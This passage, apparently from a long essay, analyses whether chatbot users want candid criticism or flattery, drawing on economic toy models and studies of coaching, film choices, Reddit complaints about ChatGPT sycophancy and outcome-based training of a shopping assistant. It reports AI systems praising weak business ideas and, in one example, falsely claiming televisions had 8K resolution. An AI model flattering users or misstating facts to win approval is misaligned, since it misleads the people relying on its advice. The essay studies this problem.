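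Judging by these markets, criticism of the meal-box founder's plan is the kind people pay for, like criticism of the spreadsheet. She can confirm the $5 loss with a calculator, she has a month before she leaves her job, and nobody else needs to know that she got the price wrong. The authors who used Google's tool were as unaware of their errors as she is of hers, but they expected reviewers to look for some. She has no reviewer or deadline to prompt her to get the plan checked before she resigns.

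Novelists, programmers and researchers all receive criticism at a particular stage of their work rather than constantly, from someone whose job is to find faults. A novelist who pays £930 for an editor's report may still want her husband to say he loved the book. A chatbot company might therefore find more demand for a separate review function, which users turn on before they submit or sign something, than for a chatbot that is equally critical in every conversation. However, such a function would reach only people who think to use it, which may leave out those who need it most.

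### Buyers who differ from ordinary users

These predictions could overstate how much criticism the average chatbot user wants, because people who buy criticism are not typical. Suppose 1,000 people finish a novel this year and 50 of them pay editors £930 each for an assessment. The editors earn £46,500 regardless of how many of the other 950 would pay £300, can't afford any fee or would pay to avoid hearing an editor's opinion. A chatbot has to serve all 1,000, and the people who would avoid an editor may be the ones who most enjoy the chatbot's compliments.

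Coaches select their clients too. Nearly all the coaches surveyed by Coutu and Kauffman agreed that executives with serious character flaws or deep-seated behavioural problems were poor candidates for coaching. They said that people with ironclad beliefs or severe narcissism are usually unwilling to look inwards. If coaches turn such people away, we can learn little from satisfied clients about how everyone else would respond to the same conversations. The researchers who submitted papers to the computer science conference are also an unusual group, because in their field a single error can invalidate a proof and reviewers routinely look for one.

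When employers pay for criticism, their spending may not reflect what the recipients want at all. Suppose a manager's habit of interrupting people costs his company $20,000 a year in lost ideas and resignations, and a coach could cure it for $5,000. The manager would gain perhaps $1,000 from a better bonus, but hearing about the habit would hurt him as much as losing $3,000. The company would gain $15,000 by hiring the coach, while the manager would pay up to $2,000 to avoid the coaching. Industry figures would include the coach's $5,000 fee but not the manager's $2,000 loss.

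Some employers buy coaching for so many employees that it is hard to tell what each one wants. The International Coaching Federation describes a programme at the Saudi Electricity Company in which more than 800 employees take part each year, covering 85% of the people the company is preparing for leadership. Some are probably keen to hear about their weaknesses, but others may attend because refusing could hurt their careers.

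Employers could make candid chatbots common at work in the same way, whether or not their staff would have chosen them. But while a company can enforce code review by blocking unapproved changes, few companies could stop an employee from showing a plan to a second chatbot. A restaurant manager who dislikes the company chatbot's criticism of his menu prices can open a more agreeable one on his phone.

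## Does the answer change when people choose on reflection?

The restaurant manager who opens a more agreeable chatbot might have agreed a month earlier, before setting any prices, that something should check them. If people want more criticism when they plan ahead or look back than when they are about to hear it, choices made right after a chat understate how much criticism they want on reflection. Researchers have studied such differences mostly with films, news articles and social media posts, and less often with AI advice.

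### What people say they want

When people describe their ideal AI, they mention truthfulness most often. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 answers from people in 75 countries, who had imagined giving an AI its core principles and described in a few sentences how it should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, followed by the wish for a helpful, friendly or caring AI in 23% and politeness in 22%.

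Most people who asked for truthfulness wanted the AI to get its facts right, and many wanted it to admit when it was unsure. An AI could do both without mentioning that a meal box loses $5. A few people wanted the truth even if it "hurts", but they were mostly objecting to censorship and political correctness. Another 18% did not want an AI to influence its users, some because they wanted to make their own decisions. Such a person might want to see the founder's arithmetic but resent advice not to resign.

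People also answered quickly. Their answers averaged 40 words, and a typical respondent took 13 minutes to complete the survey of about 20 questions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the answers as "top of mind" and note that people may leave out anything they take for granted. The 49% is therefore a stated preference, which people might or might not keep after thinking about what criticism involves.

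The researchers also checked 50 conversations between survey participants and AI models. Twelve answers made factual claims, and nine of those answers contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most errors. Two cases can't show how common this is, but a person who sincerely wants accuracy can evidently choose against it without noticing. Reflection alone would not help such a person, who needs a way to tell which answer is more accurate.

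People also complain about AI flattery without being asked. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, collected by searching a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for words related to sycophancy. One user tested ChatGPT with weak business ideas, and it supported every one. Another lost all motivation for a project after realising that their confidence in it had come from ChatGPT's praise.

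However, people in the forum expressed liking for this behaviour about as often as dislike. Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.46% of the discussions expressed serious concerns about sycophancy and 9.96% expressed positive feelings about it or related behaviour. People who valued the affirmation were often dealing with trauma, mental health problems or loneliness. The estimates come from matching words against lists, a crude method, so the half-point difference means little. Complaints about flattery are also not necessarily requests for criticism, since a user who is tired of hearing that every question is "beautiful" may only want a shorter answer.

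### When a plan and a choice conflict

People can want criticism in general and still turn it down when it is offered. A critic's opinion was worth $90 to the man with the craft stall and would hurt as much as losing $60, so he seemed to have good reason to want it. But that comparison leaves out that the criticism would hurt as soon as he read it, while the $90 benefit would come later, when he would otherwise have lost money.

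Suppose that, like the student with the essay, he counts anything that happens later at 60% of its value. If he is choosing whether to hear the critic today, the hurt is immediate but the gain comes later. He values the gain at 0.6 × $90 = $54, which is less than the $60 of hurt, so he refuses. If he is choosing today whether to hear a critic next month, both the hurt and the gain are in the future, so the opinion is worth 0.6 × ($90 − $60) = $18 to him, and he accepts.

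Next month, the hurt will be immediate again and he will want to back out. If he expects this, he would pay up to $18 today for an arrangement that stops him.

When the expected hurt is $60, impatience changes his answer only if the gain is between $60 and $100. He accepts in advance if the gain is more than $60, but on the spot only if it is more than $100, because 0.6 × $100 = $60. Choosing in advance would not make him want an opinion on his finished poem, because it would hurt him without any later gain. Impatience is not the meal-box founder's main problem either. Her salary is at stake, so even an impatient person in her position would probably want to hear about the $5 loss if they suspected it. Reflection would help her mainly by leading her to ask what could be wrong with the plan.

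In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) examine how a company can misread people who are in conflict with themselves. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away. In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self, and goes through a stream of items such as posts or videos. When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically moves on to the next one. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to visit at all, allowing for the time the impulsive self is likely to waste.

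The same reasoning can apply to a chatbot. Suppose each useful reply is worth 3 points to the founder's deliberate self, and every reply takes time worth 1 point to her. After each useful reply, there is an 80% chance that she has something else worth asking, so she gets five useful replies on average. But a pleasant reply may keep her typing on impulse after she has got what she came for. If each reply has a probability p of doing this, she reads an average of p ÷ (1 − p) useless replies.

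| Chance that a reply keeps her going on impulse | Useful replies | Wasted replies | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| 90% | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| 95% | 5 | 19 | −9 |

As a company made its chatbot more flattering, her conversations would grow from 5 replies to 14, but she would get less out of them. At 95%, a visit would no longer be worth her time, and she would suddenly stop coming. Kleinberg and colleagues find this pattern in their model and compare it to going "cold turkey". But a longer conversation can also be a good sign. If the chance that she has something else worth asking rose to 90%, she would get 10 useful replies instead of 5. The company can't tell these cases apart by counting messages, even in a well-designed A/B test.

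### Choosing in advance

A simple way to find out what people want on reflection is to have them choose for a later day. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999), in *Mixing virtue and vice*, did this with films. Participants chose from 24 films, including "lowbrow" ones such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral* and "highbrow" ones such as *Schindler's List*. A lowbrow film was picked by 66% of those choosing for the same evening, 37% of those choosing for a week later, and 29% of those choosing for two weeks later. Another experiment in the same paper found a similar pattern with lottery tickets, some of which could win instantly and others only in a later draw.

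Delay may not account for the whole shift. People who choose several things at once tend to pick a mixture, so some participants may have included a serious film for variety. Unlike criticism, a highbrow film also doesn't tell viewers they have made a mistake. The experiment supports the idea that people choose worthier things for later, but it can't show how much choosing in advance would raise demand for criticism.

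Film rental customers behaved similarly. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) studied 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that posted DVDs from a list each customer had made. Customers chose what to rent in advance but decided what to watch on the day. Over four months, they kept documentaries and other improving films longer than action films. If the first of two films they rented was the more improving one, the chance that they returned the two in reverse order rose by 1.3% from a baseline of 12%. Customers therefore kept to their earlier choices most of the time.

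Customers kept serious films longer than others, but the difference shrank as they gained experience. Milkman and colleagues think that people learned about their own impatience and got better at controlling it. Customers might also have learned to stop renting serious films they would never watch. For criticism, the first explanation implies that experience would bring people's immediate choices closer to their plans, while the second implies that it would make their plans less ambitious.

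Choices people make in advance can reflect wishful thinking, even when they pay for them. Milkman and colleagues cite research on gym members who bought flat-fee contracts but went so rarely that paying for each visit would have cost less. Similarly, a novelist could subscribe to a year of tough monthly critiques and leave most of them unread.

### Standing instructions as advance choices

Chatbot users can also ask for criticism in advance. ChatGPT has offered preset personalities, including one called "candid", and it lets people write standing instructions that apply to all their later conversations. Someone who writes "point out the flaws in my reasoning" doesn't yet know which flaws will come up, so they are agreeing in advance to criticism that may hurt.

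About 8% of the discussions that Noshin and colleagues collected were about instructions or prompts for reducing sycophancy. The user who had tested ChatGPT with weak business ideas told it to challenge faulty reasoning and correct factual errors gently, and was pleased with the result. Others asked it to look for their blind spots, or to copy the methods of a therapist who had helped them. These people made some effort to get criticism, so their wish for it is more credible than a survey answer.

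The 8% doesn't measure how many people use such instructions, because the researchers searched for discussions of sycophancy. A company's count of who changes the setting could also mislead, because most users keep the default model and probably leave the other settings alone too. Noshin and colleagues suggest that chatbots ask new users about their preferences from time to time during the first weeks. A company would learn much more about what people want if it offered everyone a choice between a candid and a supportive style, with neither preselected. It could then count how many switched after their first unwelcome review.

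People might also drop a critical setting because it works badly and gives them poor criticism. Some Reddit users felt that customising ChatGPT made it less intelligent. Others found that small changes in wording mattered, such as starting an instruction with "Be" instead of "You are". People who keep the setting may still get a good deal of flattery. Even the objective chatbot that Naveed and Fain built gave more positive feedback on work that the user claimed to like.

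Standing instructions also fit a distinction people make themselves. In the answers Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed, people often separated what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request, which supports the idea of a separate review function.

### Asking what people would ideally want

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people to look at posts about news articles and rate how much they "actually" wanted to read each one and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers used the ratings to train algorithms that predicted each kind of preference, then recommended an article to each of 6,488 new participants. For example, the actual-preference algorithm was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal, while the ideal-preference algorithm was more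 likely to suggest personal finance tips.

The main comparison covered 2,504 people for whom the two algorithms recommended different articles. Only 40% of those who got the ideal recommendation chose to read the article, compared with 52% of those who got the actual one. Everyone then had to read their recommended article. People enjoyed the ideal articles less (3.52 versus 4.02 on a seven-point scale) but felt better off for having read them (3.91 versus 3.20). They were also slightly more inclined to use the service again and said they would pay 19% more per month for it.

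People might well rate useful criticism the same way, as low in enjoyment but high in value. If so, a chatbot company that looked only at clicks or enjoyment would reject a version that its customers considered better for them. But nobody in the experiment paid or had a chance to come back, and reading about budgets is less painful than hearing that one's own budget is wrong.

People who think about what they want may also ask for less challenge than they already get. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues showed 806 Twitter users about 20 tweets each in February 2023. Half came from Twitter's algorithm, which favoured posts people were likely to react to, and half were the latest from accounts the user followed. For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see others like it. They rated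 the algorithm's political tweets lower than the political tweets among the latest posts, although Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm increased time spent on the site.

The researchers then worked out what each person's feed would look like if it contained only the ten tweets they had rated highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

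Chatbot users who had time to think might similarly ask for a calmer AI that gushes less but still agrees with them. The evidence for this is limited, because the researchers had only 20 tweets per person to choose from, and these may have included few polite posts by political opponents. An opponent's tweet also differs from candid criticism, since it may be wrong and is rarely about the reader.

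### Rating advice once the outcome is known

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested advice from an AI shopping assistant. The researchers trained two versions of the assistant, with another AI playing the customer and judging each conversation. For one version, the simulated customer gave its judgment as soon as the conversation ended. For the other, it was first told how the purchase had turned out. The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with one version or the other. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but had to rely on the assistant to find out which products met it. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could return it, and participants gave a second rating.

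| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In one example, the first version claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the second admitted that none of the options had it. People initially rated the two versions about equally, so the bad news seems to have barely lowered the more honest version's ratings. But that news was about televisions, and the honest version might have been less popular if it had criticised something the shopper had made.

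Immediate ratings go wrong here because they depend on what people expect to happen, and the chatbot has just changed those expectations. The craft stall shows how this could favour a flatterer. As before, the man has a 60% chance of earning $250 and a 40% chance of losing $300. He rates each adviser by how much he expects to earn after the conversation. A flatterer convinces him that his plan is 95% likely to be sound, so he expects to earn

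0.95 × $250 − 0.05 × $300 = $222.50

In reality, his expected profit is only 0.6 × $250 − 0.4 × $300 = $30. The critic catches three-quarters of the flaws, which leaves a 10% chance that he goes ahead with a flawed plan. With the critic's help, he both expects and earns an average of

0.6 × $250 − 0.1 × $300 = $120

The man therefore rates the flatterer higher, at $222.50 to $120, if he rates them straight away, but rates the critic higher, at $120 to $30, if he waits for the results. Subtracting the $60 of hurt from the critic's $120 still leaves the critic ahead, at $60 to $30.

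Judgments made in hindsight can also be wrong. The man might blame the critic for a flaw that nobody could have spotted, or thank the flatterer after a lucky month. People who act on good criticism may also never see what it saved them from. If the founder corrects her price before she opens, she may remember only that the chatbot spoiled her evening, not the losses she avoided. Similarly, participants in Liang and colleagues' experiment who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating.

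The researchers propose that a model simulate the likely consequences of advice and show them to whoever is rating it. A simulation could show the founder how her year would have gone without the warning. However, their results for training a more candid AI are modest. Training the model to be honest about televisions apparently did little to stop it from agreeing with people on other subjects. On a standard test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the version trained on outcomes scored 0.667, compared with 0.700 for the version trained on immediate ratings and 0.685 for the original model.

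### Respectable answers and weak moments

A sceptic could argue that the answers people give on reflection show only what sounds respectable. People can easily say that they would ideally read about pensions or hear honest feedback, and the gym members' behaviour suggests that people can deceive themselves even when they are paying.

But people often give reflective answers that don't sound respectable. The Twitter users asked for fewer posts from their political opponents. One person in the survey that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed wrote that "a false compassion would go a long way", even though an AI has no feelings. Many Reddit users openly defended ChatGPT's praise, though anonymity may have made this easier. A wish to look good probably makes people overstate their demand for criticism, but it can't explain all their answers.

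Researchers could test the sceptic's view by varying what the criticism is about. People who only want to sound open-minded should ask for criticism of everything, including a finished poem, while people who are thinking about consequences should ask for it mainly when they can still use it. Most people treat medical tests this way, wanting them mainly when they can act on the results.

The opposite argument is that reflective wishes are the real ones and momentary choices are lapses. Kleinberg and colleagues assume this in their model, where they treat the deliberate self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. The assumption seems right for the guest with the crisps, but their model can't prove it. The economists Ericson and Laibson point out that people can give priority to present experience without having inconsistent preferences or wanting anyone to restrain them. A woman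 who wants comfort on the evening she loses her job may have wanted the same thing if asked a month before, and may be glad of it a month later.

A person in the moment may also know things that the planner didn't. She may have heard the same objection from three friends that day, or be too tired to think about it properly. The planner doesn't feel the hurt and can easily underestimate it. But a person about to hear bad news may overestimate how long it will hurt, as the patients who adapted to irreversible surgery suggest.

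Neither preference should therefore count automatically, and it makes more sense to ask what each choice leaves out. When the man refuses an opinion on his stall, he undervalues $90 that he will care about just as much when the time comes, so his advance choice is the better guide. With the poem, his two choices agree, and a chatbot that insisted on criticising it would overrule both. For someone in distress, the immediate wish for comfort may be the better guide that evening, if no decision depends on the criticism yet. The founder has a month before she leaves her job. A chatbot could reasonably encourage her tonight if it could be sure of telling her about the $5 before she gives notice, but it can't be sure that she will come back.

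### Checking what people say on reflection

Researchers can make reflective answers more credible by giving them real consequences. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people's choice of chatbot could take effect, but only for a conversation minutes later. To test choices made further ahead, a company could ask a user on Monday whether they want criticism of a plan they will upload on Friday, and then act on the answer.

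A binding choice is stronger evidence, because people who make one expect temptation and want protection from it. Milkman and colleagues describe a bank in the Philippines that offered some of its former clients savings accounts designed to hold them to their plans. Among women, those who gave more impatient answers to hypothetical questions were more likely to accept. A chatbot could similarly let users lock a candid setting for a month. The man with the stall would pay up to $18 for such a lock, so a fee of even a few dollars would identify people who really wanted it. Those who declined might still want criticism, since some people dislike being unable to change their minds.

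Researchers can also ask the same people again. Someone who has never had a bad review may ask for candour without knowing what it is like. If they still want it after three months of criticism, their preference is much more convincing. Researchers should also count the people who drop out, because those who remain will tend to be the ones who liked it.

Satisfaction afterwards is hard to interpret because people may not connect later effects with the chatbot. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the affirming chatbot rated it more highly than others rated the neutral one, but they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and survey questions about the chatbot alone would not have revealed it.

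A direct test of criticism could combine these checks. Researchers would recruit people with real plans, some unfinished and some already carried out, and randomly assign them to choose between a candid and a supportive review either on the spot or a week ahead. Half of those who chose ahead could change their minds on the day. If impatience matters, more people should choose candour a week ahead, and some of them should then back out, mainly when the plan is unfinished and the stakes are moderate. If people choose candour only because it sounds good, they should choose it about as often for plans already carried out as for unfinished ones.
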